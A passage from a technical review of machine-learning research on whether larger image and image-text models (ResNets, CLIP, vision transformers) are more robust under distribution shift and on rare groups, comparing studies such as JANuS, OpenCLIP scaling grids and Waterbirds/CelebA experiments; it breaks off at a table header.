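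At both data scales, the larger network is slightly worse on sketches and renditions and slightly better on ImageNet-A, which the average does not show. The networks could be learning different things, but ImageNet-A and the renditions cover only 35 of the classes here, which makes those scores noisier. The scaling rule that Feuer and colleagues followed also normally raises image resolution along with depth and width, so the number of parameters may not be the only thing that changed.

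The absolute scores are probably too high, because Feuer and colleagues tested each network every 32 passes and reported the best average it reached on the shifted data. Someone deploying a classifier could not choose when to stop training this way, because they would not yet have the shifted data. Every network had the same advantage, so the comparison between sizes should be less biased than the scores.

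Feuer and colleagues found that adding parameters could even lower OOD accuracy on the smallest datasets, those with 120,000 images or fewer. This fits the Google grid, where model size also helped least when images were scarce.

Size looked much more useful in the same paper's survey of about 650 released models. Only 86 had more than 100 million parameters, but 54 of them ranked in the top 100 for average OOD accuracy. The survey did not hold training data fixed or adjust for ID accuracy, so it can't show that the extra parameters caused the higher accuracy. Architecture can also matter a good deal. In the controlled experiments, a vision transformer with 88% as many parameters as the ResNet-50 was trained on the same 1.2 million images. It averaged 46.4% on the shifted tests, 19 points below the ResNet-50, although its ID accuracy was also 8.5 points lower.

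### More images against more parameters

Adding data to JANuS, unlike adding parameters, improved OOD accuracy far more than the change in ID accuracy can account for. When the training set grew from 240,000 to 1.2 million images, the ResNet-50's ID accuracy rose by 0.4 points and its average OOD accuracy by 14.4. The smaller ResNet-26 trained on 240,000 images also beat the ResNet-50 trained on 120,000 on the shifted tests, by 47.6% to 42.4%, even though its ID accuracy was 1.2 points lower.

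However, the extra images differed in kind from the originals, because Feuer and colleagues enlarged the collection by adding new sources, including captioned pictures from the web. The ResNet-50 gained 19 points on sketches and 22 on renditions, but only 3 on ImageNetV2. One likely reason is that web images include more drawings and paintings than the original images do, in which case some of the supposedly unfamiliar test images resembled the new training data.

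Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, separated the amount of data from its variety more carefully. They pretrained networks on random samples of ImageNet or of iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, then fine-tuned them on 129,000 animal photographs from iWildCam, a dataset on which pretrained networks follow their own accuracy trend. The OOD test images came from cameras that had supplied none of the training images. They scored the networks by macro F1, which combines missed animals with false alarms and gives rare species as much weight as common ones.

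Pretraining on less data lowered the trend. Networks pretrained on 5,000 images were about as robust as those trained from scratch, but pretraining on 25,000 images, about a fifth of the number used for fine-tuning, clearly improved robustness. Pretraining on the full ImageNet training set improved it further.

Changing the network mostly moved a model along the trend, whereas changing the amount of pretraining data moved the trend itself. Ramanujan and colleagues gave the same ImageNet pretraining to a range of architectures, including the old AlexNet, the compact MobileNet-V3 and DenseNet. The results scattered around one line, and for most architectures the scatter showed no consistent direction as fine-tuning went on. This is only indirect evidence about size, because the architectures differ in much more than parameter count and the experiment did not scale up any one of them. The researchers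 also chose iWildCam because earlier work had found an unusually large benefit from pretraining there, so the effect of data may be weaker on other datasets.

The variety of the pretraining data mattered surprisingly little in these experiments. Pretraining on ImageNet's 600 classes of objects made networks about as robust as pretraining on its 400 classes of animals, even though the final task was to identify animals. With the total fixed at 60,000 images, using more classes with fewer images in each made no difference. Merging the 1,000 labels into 232 broader ones lowered robustness only slightly. However, natural images helped much more than computer-generated fractals, even when there were ten times as many fractals.

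The apparent conflict with JANuS, where new sources seemed to matter, may arise because the two experiments test different shifts. Recognising drawings may require drawings in the training data, while handling photographs from a new camera may mainly require general visual features, which a network can learn from many kinds of photograph. Neither experiment tests this explanation directly.

### What a network does with spare capacity

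The experiments so far trained networks to predict a label from an image. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* compares this with a different approach. A generative classifier learns what the images in each class look like. To classify a new image x, it estimates how probable that image would be under each class y and applies Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) p(y)

The image version of the classifier in this experiment was a diffusion model, the kind of network that many image generators use, which learns to remove noise from pictures. For each class, the researchers added noise to the image and measured how well the network removed it when told to assume that class. The classifier then picked the class with the best result.

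The generative classifiers did better than ordinary training on two natural shifts. On Camelyon17, a collection of tumour images from different hospitals, they reached 90.8% OOD accuracy, against 78.3% for ordinary training. On FMoW satellite images from a later date, their accuracy in the worst region was 35.8%, against 27.5%. But the diffusion model had 395 million parameters, compared with 26 million for the ResNet-50, so size could plausibly explain the difference.

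To check, the researchers trained a ResNet-50, a ResNet-101 and a ResNet-152 in the ordinary way, trying four learning rates and four strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) for each. The larger networks did no better on Camelyon17 or on the artificial Waterbirds images. On FMoW, accuracy improved from the ResNet-50 to the ResNet-101, but not from the ResNet-101 to the ResNet-152.

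The researchers confidently conclude that size does not explain the advantage of generative classifiers, but their image experiments support a narrower conclusion. A ResNet-152 has only a little more than twice as many parameters as a ResNet-50, far fewer than the generative classifier's 395 million. Their text experiment is a better control. They trained a generative and an ordinary classifier with the same architecture and parameter count to recognise toxic comments. The generative one had a worst-group accuracy of 61.4%, compared with 35.7% for the ordinary one, but its ID accuracy was lower, at 79.8% against 91.4%. Changing the training objective therefore raised worst-group accuracy and lowered ID accuracy without any change in size.

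Making the generative classifiers larger had mixed results. On FMoW, it significantly improved both ID and OOD accuracy, unlike the step from ResNet-101 to ResNet-152. On Camelyon17, a model 5.5 times as large did significantly worse on the new hospital. The researchers attributed this to overfitting on limited data, the explanation Djolonga and colleagues also gave for their overtrained ResNet.

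One proposed mechanism could explain why the value of extra parameters depends on the training objective. Once an ordinary classifier gets most of its training examples right by relying on a misleading cue, its loss on them falls almost to zero and they stop changing the weights, so any spare capacity goes to memorising the exceptions. A generative classifier has to account for the whole image, so it always has more to learn from every example. The researchers measured how strongly individual examples influenced the weights during training on the toxic comments. The influence of the majority examples soon vanished in the ordinary classifier but remained steady, and even grew slightly, in the generative one.

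If the same happens with images, larger generative classifiers should gain more than larger ordinary ones, as they did on FMoW. The Camelyon17 results fit this less well, since larger ResNets did not improve and the larger diffusion model did worse. But OOD accuracy on Camelyon17 is so scattered that both results are less certain.

### Taking parameters away

Researchers can also make a network smaller by pruning it (removing some of its weights) without changing the training data. If extra parameters improved robustness beyond their effect on standard accuracy, a heavily pruned network should fall below the trend between standard accuracy and accuracy under distribution shift.

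In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) used six methods to prune three kinds of CIFAR-10 network, removing between 50% and 95% of the weights. They tested the networks on CIFAR-10.1, a rebuilt test set of natural images, and on artificially corrupted images. Across the pruning methods, accuracy on the original test set often strongly predicted accuracy on the shifted images. This relation did not hold for corruptions such as pixelation and added noise, which change an image's fine detail. CIFAR-10.1 differs from the original test set mainly in broader features, as images with altered brightness or contrast do. On this natural shift, removing most of a network's weights therefore seems to change its accuracy mainly as its accuracy on the original test set would predict.

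Some pruned networks were more robust to noise than expected. They were found by searching a randomly initialized network for a smaller network that already works, rather than by training the full network and then pruning it. For noise and similar corruptions, this approach could reverse the usual relation, so that networks with lower ID accuracy had higher OOD accuracy. Whether pruning helped depended on the architecture and the pruning method as well as the number of weights removed, so parameter count alone explains little.

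A pruned network differs slightly from a small network trained from scratch. In the more traditional pruning methods, the large network is trained first, and its training determines which weights are kept. The result is therefore better evidence of how many weights a classifier needs after training than of how many it needs during training.

Distillation, in which one network learns from the outputs of another, raises a similar problem. Feuer and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 trained on 2.4 million images was about as robust as a CLIP ResNet-50 trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. But for that run they used labels from a larger CLIP model trained on the 400 million pairs, so the ResNet-50 benefited indirectly from many more images than it saw.

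Whole families of recent models have this complication. Meta's DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from images without labels or captions, each come in several sizes. Meta trained the largest model in each family directly, with about 1 billion parameters in DINOv2 and 7 billion in DINOv3, and distilled it into the smaller ones. Comparing sizes within either family therefore means comparing a teacher with its students. The DINOv2 model with 86 million parameters that had the smallest regional difference on GeoDE is one of those students. Its result shows that a small network can perform similarly across regions, but not that it could do so without learning from a larger one.

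## Image-text models trained at several sizes and data scales

Image-text models such as CLIP do far better on shifted images than ImageNet-trained classifiers with the same ImageNet accuracy. The best of them are also large, so size may explain the advantage. OpenAI kept CLIP's training data private, but other groups have trained similar models of several sizes on public data, so researchers can compare sizes while keeping the data fixed.

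### How CLIP learns and how far it beats the trend

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a caption. During training they work on a large batch of matching pairs. Write s(b, c) for the cosine similarity between image b and caption c, which is highest when their two lists point in the same direction. The loss for image b is

−log [ exp(s(b, b)/τ) / Σ_c exp(s(b, c)/τ) ],

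where the sum runs over every caption in the batch and τ is a scaling factor that the model also learns. The loss is small when an image is much closer to its own caption than to the others. A mirror-image term compares each caption with all the images, and training minimises the average of the two.

According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, zero-shot CLIP models shrink the robustness gap by up to 75%. Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, give a baseline for measuring their effective robustness. Using the ImageNet-trained classifiers that Taori and colleagues had collected, they fitted the line

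logit(OOD) = 0.76 × logit(ID) − 1.49,

where OOD is the average accuracy on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R (the set of renditions) and ImageNet-Sketch. At 75% on ImageNet the line predicts 34%. OpenAI's ViT-L/14, which has that ImageNet accuracy, averages 72%, so its effective robustness is about 38 points. (ViT stands for vision transformer, the letter gives the size, from B for base through L to H for huge, and the number is the width of a patch in pixels.)

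OpenAI's researchers expected something like this, because a model that has never trained on ImageNet can't learn patterns that hold only in that dataset. They found that the advantage shrank as they gave CLIP more labelled ImageNet examples. But CLIP also differs from ordinary classifiers in its data, loss and use of captions, and any of these could explain the advantage.

### The images matter more than the captions

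In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, their source, the training captions, the text prompts used in testing, and the loss function.

"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" tested whether training on captions makes a model more robust than training on class labels. Its ImageNet-Captions dataset pairs 463,622 labeled ImageNet training photographs with their original titles, descriptions and tags from Flickr. One ResNet-50 was trained on these captions with CLIP's method, and another on the class labels of the same photographs. Both followed roughly the same trend between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under distribution shift, far below OpenAI's CLIP models.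 Starting with OpenAI's trained text network raised accuracy but added no effective robustness.

They also ran the reverse experiment, removing most of the language from YFCC-15M, a dataset of about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs that does make CLIP more robust. They fine-tuned a network that had learned from the images alone, using the 11% of photographs whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average under shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on all the captions. Changing the prompts helped no more than mixing in random guesses would. Several similar losses gave little or no effective robustness when the training images came from ImageNet.

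Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution is almost entirely responsible for CLIP's robustness. Their experiments provide good evidence against captions as the main cause, but less direct evidence against scale. They ruled out the number of images by citing earlier work in which training on random subsets of a dataset left effective robustness unchanged. They didn't vary model size, and relied instead on OpenAI's finding that size and architecture made no difference to CLIP's robustness.

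In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) followed up by training CLIP models on six sources, including Flickr, Reddit, Wikipedia and the stock-photo site Shutterstock. All six gave the same line on ImageNetV2. On the other shifts the lines differed, and no source was best on all of them. For example, Shutterstock gave the highest accuracy on sketches, while Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. Mixing two sources gave a line between the two originals, even when the mixture had twice as many images.

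They explain this with a simple model of two-class data. The training data have a direction θ that separates the classes, and the ID and OOD test sets have directions θ₁ and θ₂. Write ρ₁ and ρ₂ for how strongly the signal in each test set stands out from the noise. For a linear classifier, and with Φ⁻¹ for the probit, they prove that

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ [ρ₂ cos(θ₂, θ) / (ρ₁ cos(θ₁, θ))] × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy).

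The number of training examples and the quality of the training algorithm determine how far along the line a classifier is, but they cancel out of the slope, which depends on how well the training data align with each test set. Mixing two sources gives an intermediate θ and therefore an intermediate slope. The theorem has no separate term for model size.

Nguyen and colleagues state that effective robustness is independent of model size, but all the CLIP models they trained used a ResNet-50. Their evidence is that OpenAI's models of different sizes fall on one line, and that the developers of OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, observed that models trained on 15 million pairs or fewer follow the same trend as OpenAI's, which were trained on 400 million. This evidence is only suggestive, because their results show that the source of the images can move the line, so a comparison across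 sources could hide an effect of size or create a false one.

### A grid of sizes, data scales and training lengths

A better test draws all the training data from one source. In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) trained OpenCLIP models on LAION, a public collection of image-caption pairs from the web. They crossed three architectures (ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14) with three data scales (80 million, 400 million and 2 billion pairs) and three training lengths (3, 13 and 34 billion samples seen). Samples seen include repeats, so the longest training makes about 425 passes through the smallest dataset and about 15 through the largest. They trained two larger models, ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14, at only one setting each because more runs would have taken too much compute.

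Cherti and colleagues summarise the results with power laws of the form

E = βC^α,

where E is the error rate and C is the total computation used in training. For OpenCLIP, α is −0.11 on ImageNet and −0.13 on the shifted test sets. For OpenAI's models it is −0.16 and −0.24. With ten times the computation, OpenCLIP's error would therefore fall by 22% on ImageNet and 26% under shift, and OpenAI's by 31% and 42%.

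It is tempting to read the steeper exponents as a sign that scale brings effective robustness. But eliminating C from the two laws only gives a curve that relates one error rate to the other:

E_OOD = k × E_ID^(α_OOD / α_ID).

Models of every size could lie exactly on this curve. Whether the curve is above or below the trend for ImageNet-trained classifiers depends on the constants as well as the exponents. Ordinary classifiers can also improve faster under shift than on ImageNet. On the steep part of the ImageNet-A trend, raising ImageNet accuracy from 76% to 80% cuts ImageNet error by 17% but ImageNet-A error by about 32%, from 100% to 68%, even though these classifiers have no effective robustness.

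The exponents also don't isolate the effect of model size, because Cherti and colleagues fitted them to the best models at each level of computation, and those models also differ in data scale and training length. The OpenAI exponents come from only three models.

### Larger models on the same data

The individual results are more useful. These four models trained on the 2 billion image-text pairs for 34 billion samples. The figures are zero-shot accuracies in percent.

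| Model | Parameters | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 151 million | 66.5 | 58.2 | 48.8 | 76.5 | 53.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 150 million | 70.2 | 62.3 | 56.1 | 80.6 | 56.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | 428 million | 75.2 | 67.7 | 65.5 | 87.4 | 63.3 |
| ViT-H/14 | 986 million | 78.0 | 70.8 | 69.7 | 89.3 | 66.6 |

On ImageNetV2, increasing model size seems to add nothing beyond the gain in ordinary accuracy. The four models are 4.6, 4.5, 4.4 and 4.5 points above the linear trend from 2019. Perception Encoder is nearly 6 points above it, but it differs from the four models in more than size.

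Results on the other shifts vary more. From ViT-B/16 to ViT-H/14, error falls by 26% on ImageNet, 24% on sketches, 31% on ObjectNet and 45% on ImageNet-R. ObjectNet covers only 113 classes and ImageNet-R only 200, so their error rates aren't strictly comparable with ImageNet's.

Extra parameters don't account for all of the improvement down the table. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 have almost exactly the same number of parameters, but ViT-B/16 cuts the image into smaller patches and does nearly three times as much computation. Switching from ViT-B/32 to ViT-B/16 accounts for 7 of the 21 points gained on ObjectNet.

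Increasing model size helps more when there is more data, as in the Google experiments with ResNets. With training fixed at 34 billion samples seen, moving from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14 cuts the average error on the five shifted test sets by 10% with 80 million image-text pairs, 19% with 400 million and 22% with 2 billion.

In the same way, too short a training run can hide the benefit of more data. Increasing the dataset from 400 million to 2 billion pairs barely changed ViT-B/32's ImageNet accuracy after 3 billion training samples (57.1% to 57.4%) and slightly lowered it after 13 billion (63.2% to 62.5%). The extra pairs helped only after 34 billion samples, when they raised accuracy from 64.1% to 66.5%. For ViT-B/16, the larger dataset slightly lowered accuracy after 3 billion samples but raised it by a point after 13 billion.

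The grid also allows sizes to be compared at equal computation, which is one way to make the comparison fair. Total computation is about the same for ViT-B/32 trained for 34 billion samples, ViT-B/16 for 13 billion and ViT-L/14 for 3 billion. When trained on the 2 billion pairs, these models average 52.5%, 55.9% and 57.6% under shift, so the largest is the most accurate even though it saw less than a tenth as many samples as the smallest. It is also the most accurate on ImageNet, at 68.9%, so these averages don't show whether it is more robust than its ImageNet accuracy would predict.

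### Models with the same ImageNet accuracy

Measured against the baseline from Crabbé and colleagues, effective robustness rises with each of the four models down the table, from 25 points for ViT-B/32 to 28, 33 and 34. They report a similar rise, from 24 to 34 points, between two sizes of CoCa, an image-text model also trained to write captions.

The same ViT-L/14 has an effective robustness of only 24 points, 9 points lower, when trained on 80 million pairs for 3 billion samples, so this is weaker evidence for size than it looks. The drop is probably because CLIP models follow a steeper line than ImageNet-trained classifiers, so the distance between the lines grows as CLIP models become more accurate, whatever the cause.

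A fairer test compares CLIP models with the same ImageNet accuracy. In the grid, five pairs of models with different architectures have ImageNet accuracies within 0.2 points of each other. The last column shows the first model's average accuracy under shift minus the second's.

| First model (pairs, samples seen) | Second model (pairs, samples seen) | ImageNet | Average under shift | Difference |
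|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 (80M, 13B) | ViT-B/32 (400M, 34B) | 64.0, 64.1 | 52.2, 50.1 | +2.1 |
| ViT-L/14 (2B, 3B) | ViT-B/16 (400M, 34B) | 68.9, 69.0 | 57.6, 57.1 | +0.4 |
| ViT-L/14 (80M, 3B) | ViT-B/16 (80M, 34B) | 61.1, 61.3 | 48.3, 49.3 | −1.0 |
| ViT-B/16 (80M, 3B) | ViT-B/32 (2B, 3B) | 57.6, 57.4 | 43.5, 42.4 | +1.0 |
| ViT-B/16 (400M, 3B) | ViT-B/32 (2B, 13B) | 62.7, 62.5 | 47.8, 48.8 | −1.0 |

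The models compared in each of the bottom two rows have equal parameter counts, yet they still differ by a point in either direction. Only the 2.1-point advantage in the top row stands out from these differences, and the larger model in that row also has much smaller patches. ViT-L/14 has no consistent advantage over ViT-B/16, whose patches are nearly the same size.

The choice of data makes a bigger difference. Among the ViT-L/14 models that Crabbé and colleagues list, the one trained on OpenAI's 400 million pairs has an ImageNet accuracy of 75% and averages 72% under shift, while the one trained on LAION's 2 billion pairs has an ImageNet accuracy of 74% and averages 66% under shift.

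Li, Xie and Cubuk (2024) reach a conclusion more favourable to size in *Scaling (Down) CLIP*. They trained models on subsets of WebLI, Google's private image-caption collection, ranging from 10 million to 3.4 billion pairs. They kept the text network the same and varied the image network from ViT-Ti/16 (tiny) to ViT-L/16 (large). Most runs processed at most 3.4 billion samples, a tenth as many as in the longest OpenCLIP runs. The largest model did worst when trained for a single pass through fewer than 100 million pairs, but it moved ahead with more data, and its lead widened as the dataset grew.

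Li and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-R and sketches rose almost linearly with ImageNet accuracy. But when two models had the same ImageNet accuracy, the larger one did better on most of the shifted test sets. Four of their five image networks use the same patch size, so patch size is less likely to explain the larger models' advantage here than in the LAION grid.

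They show this only in plots, though, and don't say how large the advantage is. A smaller model needs more data or longer training to reach the same accuracy, and either may itself affect robustness. In another of their experiments, a ViT-B/32 trained on 25 million pairs was no better on ImageNet after 32 passes than after 16, but it was clearly better on sketches and renditions. Li and colleagues' result is the best evidence that size gives zero-shot models some effective robustness, but judging by the LAION grid, the effect is probably small.

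### A larger benefit after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the comparison. Cherti and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ImageNet after their longest training run on 2 billion image-text pairs. The parameter counts here cover only the image network, since a fine-tuned classifier doesn't need the text network.

| Model and image width | Parameters | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
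|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, 384 pixels | 87 million | 86.5 | 77.6 | 69.9 | 55.9 |
| ViT-L/14, 224 pixels | 304 million | 87.3 | 78.4 | 81.7 | 64.8 |
| ViT-H/14, 224 pixels | 632 million | 87.6 | 79.4 | 83.3 | 67.4 |

ViT-L/14 is less than a point better than ViT-B/16 on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but 9 points better on sketches and 12 points better on renditions, despite using smaller images. This gain in effective robustness on drawings and paintings is far too big to be noise.

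Fine-tuning on ImageNet brings all the models close together on ImageNet, but their accuracy on sketches stays near its zero-shot level, where the larger models were already ahead. The larger models therefore show more effective robustness after fine-tuning, even though size mostly moved the zero-shot models along a line relating the two accuracies. This fits the account by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, in which pretraining helps mainly with inputs that the fine-tuning data don't cover.

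Part of the difference may come from the fine-tuning. The recommended learning rate for ViT-L/14 was a fifth of the one for ViT-B/16, and smaller steps probably preserve more of what a model learned in pretraining. ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14 had nearly the same learning rate, and the larger ViT-H/14 has an advantage of 2.6 points on sketches and 1.6 on renditions.

### Training images that resemble the test images

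A common objection to all of these results is that CLIP isn't truly robust, because its training data already contain images much like the "shifted" ones.

Exact copies of test images in the training data are not a large part of the explanation. OpenAI's researchers searched for overlap between CLIP's training data and 35 test sets and found a median of 2.2%. The overlap rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. Cherti and colleagues found copies of 5.2% of ImageNet-Sketch and 3.8% of ImageNet-R in the LAION set of 400 million pairs. Removing them changed ViT-H/14's accuracy from 66.57% to 66.59% on ImageNet-Sketch and from 89.32% to 89.21% on ImageNet-R. That model trained on 2 billion pairs, so it may have seen copies that the search missed, but these would have to affect accuracy far more than the ones found to change the conclusion.

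CLIP's robustness may still come from training on images that loosely resemble the test images. A web collection contains many drawings and paintings, even if none of them is in the test set. OpenAI's researchers suggest that CLIP gets around the problem of generalisation by training on data so varied that almost everything is familiar. Their example is MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with almost no counterpart in CLIP's training data. Zero-shot CLIP scored 88% on it, worse than a simple linear classifier on the raw pixels.

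Shi, Carlini and Balashankar (2023) argue in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that the usual measure is unfair when models are trained on different data, because it controls only for accuracy on ImageNet. When they controlled for accuracy on several test sets that together covered the training data of all the models, CLIP's gains in effective robustness shrank. Crabbé and colleagues describe the result more strongly, saying that with YFCC-15M as a second in-distribution test set, none of the models was significantly more robust than the others.

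Similarity could account for much of the gap between CLIP and ImageNet-trained classifiers, and for the different lines that Nguyen and colleagues found for different sources. It explains less about models of different sizes trained on the same pairs, because they all had access to the same drawings. A larger model might still learn more from the same rare drawings. The fine-tuned models would fit that explanation, but testing it would require training models of several sizes without the drawings.

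## Training experiments on rare groups and misleading cues

A larger model might learn more than a smaller one from rare training images, such as the few drawings in a web collection, or it might only memorise them. Researchers can test this when they know which examples are rare. In Waterbirds and similar datasets, the rare examples are those where a misleading cue fails, so worst-group accuracy measures how well a model does when the cue fails. Two studies of such datasets seem to disagree. In one, larger models did much worse on the rare groups than smaller models, while in the other they did no worse and sometimes better.

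### Upweighting the rare groups

Sagawa and colleagues (2020) used Waterbirds and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Their CelebA task is to tell whether a person is blond. The 162,770 training photographs include 22,880 blond women but only 1,387 blond men, so gender is a useful but misleading cue.

In their main experiments, they weighted each training example by 1/p instead of using ERM. Here p is the share of the training set that belongs to the example's group, so all four groups counted equally. An example of a blond man therefore counted about 52 times as much as one of a woman who was not blond.

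The ResNet-10 networks trained on CelebA ranged in width from 1 to 96. The narrowest was too small to fit all the training data, and its worst-group error was 12.4% on the training set and 25.6% on the test set. As the networks got wider, training error fell to zero and average test error also fell, but worst-group test error rose to more than 60%.

In the Waterbirds experiment, Sagawa and colleagues varied the number of features in a logistic regression rather than the size of a network. They took the features that a pretrained ResNet-18 computes for each image, mixed them at random into m new features, and fitted the regression to those, with m ranging from 1 to 10,000. The lowest worst-group test error was 26.6%, at m = 90, where the model still got 17.7% of the worst group wrong in training. Among models that classified all the training data correctly, the lowest worst-group test error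 was 42.4%.

They attribute the harm to the memorisation described in the first section. Once a wide network has memorised the blond men, its loss on them is close to zero. Multiplying that loss by 52 therefore changes little, and the network can keep using gender as a cue for everyone else.

For more control, the researchers simulated 3,000 training points and varied how common the rare groups were and how informative the misleading cue was. Larger models did worse on the rare groups only when those groups were small enough and the cue was informative enough compared with the true features. When all the groups were the same size, the larger models did best. The harm also disappeared when they replaced the cue with noise.

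A strong penalty on large weights stopped even the large models from fitting every training example and greatly reduced their worst-group error. With that penalty, adding random features seemed to help on Waterbirds, but a small network was still best on CelebA. So the damage seems to depend on how closely a model fits its training data as well as on its number of parameters.

### Ordinary training

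In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) studied the case where nobody knows which examples are rare, so they can't be upweighted. They used ERM and varied the depth or width of several kinds of network, some pretrained and some trained from scratch. They tested these on Waterbirds, blond hair in CelebA, a CelebA task in which earrings are a cue for lipstick, and the language dataset MultiNLI. In MultiNLI, the model classifies whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" in the second sentence often accompany contradictions, so pairs that contain one but aren't contradictions are rare.

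Increasing model size did not worsen worst-group error in any of these setups. Among pretrained models, the error fell steadily with size on Waterbirds and, with the language model BERT, on MultiNLI, but size made no clear difference on either CelebA task. Models trained from scratch did not improve with size on any dataset.

In their headline result, Pham and colleagues report that a pretrained ResNet-152's worst-group error on Waterbirds was "approximately 18.39%" lower than a ResNet-18's, but they don't specify whether this is a relative reduction or a difference in percentage points. Elsewhere they give an ERM worst-group accuracy of 39.47%, which is an error of about 61%. A relative reduction of 18.39% from that error would be only about 11 percentage points.

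Either way, the improvement is small compared with what a different training method can achieve. For comparison, the paper cites a worst-group accuracy of 84.6% on Waterbirds for group DRO, which uses group labels to minimise the loss of whichever group is doing worst.

The effect of size is also no larger than the differences between laboratories. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) reports a worst-group accuracy of 68.8% on Waterbirds for a pretrained ResNet-50 with ERM, 29 points above the baseline from Pham and colleagues. Training settings probably explain much of that difference. Pham and colleagues used the same settings for all sizes within a series, so some of their models may have been better tuned than others.

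### Why the results are compatible

Sagawa and colleagues also tried ERM, and those results agree with the later study. Worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds, whatever the model size. Upweighting greatly reduced this error in small models, but wide networks still did about as badly as ERM models. Increasing model size therefore did harm under upweighting, not under ERM, a distinction later papers sometimes miss. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024), for example, describes the original harm as a result of ERM.

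The experiments also differ in pretraining. Pham and colleagues pretrained each larger ResNet on ImageNet, so it could start training on Waterbirds with better features. The random-feature models all started from the same ResNet-18, and increasing m only gave them more ways to combine what that network had learned. This would explain why size helped pretrained networks but not those trained from scratch.

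Evidence from language models supports this account. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found that pretrained models are robust because they generalise well from a few counterexamples to the cue. When counterexamples were very scarce, pretrained models did as badly as models trained from scratch.

It is less clear why pretrained models did not improve with size on CelebA. Perhaps pretraining on ImageNet helps a network recognise birds more than hair colour. The test is also noisy, because the standard CelebA test set has only 180 images of blond men. At an accuracy near 50%, that gives a margin of error of about 7 points, enough to hide a modest benefit or harm.

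### Removing examples from the common groups

Sagawa and colleagues also tried balancing the groups by subsampling instead of upweighting. They discarded examples at random until every group was the same size as the smallest, then trained on what remained with equal weights. On CelebA, subsampling left 3.4% of the training data, about 5,500 photographs.

With subsampling, larger models did better on the worst group as well as on average. On CelebA, a large network trained on the subsampled data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best upweighted model, a small one trained on all the data. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%. The pattern was similar on Waterbirds, where subsampling kept 4.6% of the images.

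Subsampling works where upweighting fails because it changes how much a model has to memorise. In the full dataset, a network that predicts hair colour from gender needs to memorise only a small share of the photographs. After subsampling, gender no longer predicts hair colour, so relying on it doesn't reduce how much the network has to memorise.

However, discarding so much data raises average error. The best ERM network on CelebA had an average error of 4.6%, less than half that of the subsampled network. Someone who cares mainly about average accuracy might reasonably prefer the ERM network, even though it misclassifies more than half of the blond men. Subsampling also requires group labels, which are rarely available for natural data.

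### Balancing the classes instead

Balancing only the classes, such as blond and not blond, requires no knowledge of the cue. LaBonte and colleagues tested how this balancing changes the effect of model size. They fine-tuned six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2, an image network, with 3.4 to 88 million parameters, and five sizes of BERT, with 4.4 to 109 million. They trained for a long time, without early stopping, so that any overfitting would show.

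Larger models generally had better worst-group accuracy when the classes were suitably balanced. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable balancing method, increasing model size either made no difference or lowered worst-group accuracy. The drop was most severe on CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic comments and the misleading cue is a mention of a group such as women or Muslims.

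The suitable method depends on which class contains the rare examples. In Waterbirds, only 184 of the 3,682 landbirds appear on water. Discarding landbirds until there are as many as waterbirds leaves about 56 of those 184 and lowers worst-group accuracy. In CelebA, the rare examples are blond men, who belong to the smaller class, so the same method keeps them all and improves worst-group accuracy. Repeating or upweighting examples from the smaller class works badly on CelebA, probably because the network sees the same few blond men so often that it overfits to them.

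LaBonte and colleagues also repeated the ResNet experiments from the 2021 study. Class balancing greatly increased the benefit of size on Waterbirds. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy at every size, but larger ResNets still did no better than smaller ones. Larger ConvNeXt-V2 models did improve on CelebA.

These results only partly fit the memorisation explanation. On Waterbirds and CelebA, worst-group accuracy kept improving well beyond the size at which a model could fit every training example, so fitting all the data is not always harmful. On CivilComments, it declined slightly beyond that size. LaBonte and colleagues say they don't know why the datasets differ. All their models were pretrained, unlike the CelebA networks in the 2020 study, which may partly explain why the two studies' results differ.

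### Larger models need enough pretraining data

Whether model size helps seems to depend on the amount of pretraining data. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) used ERM to fine-tune three sizes of vision transformer and three sizes of BiT, a family of ResNets. They compared pretraining on 1.3 million and 12.8 million ImageNet images.

They also pasted each bird onto both a water and a land background. The last column of the table gives the share of correctly classified birds whose prediction stayed the same when the background changed. This measures reliance on the background more directly than worst-group accuracy does. All the results are for Waterbirds, listed from the smallest model to the largest.

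| Family | Pretraining images | Parameters (millions) | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Same prediction on both backgrounds (%) |
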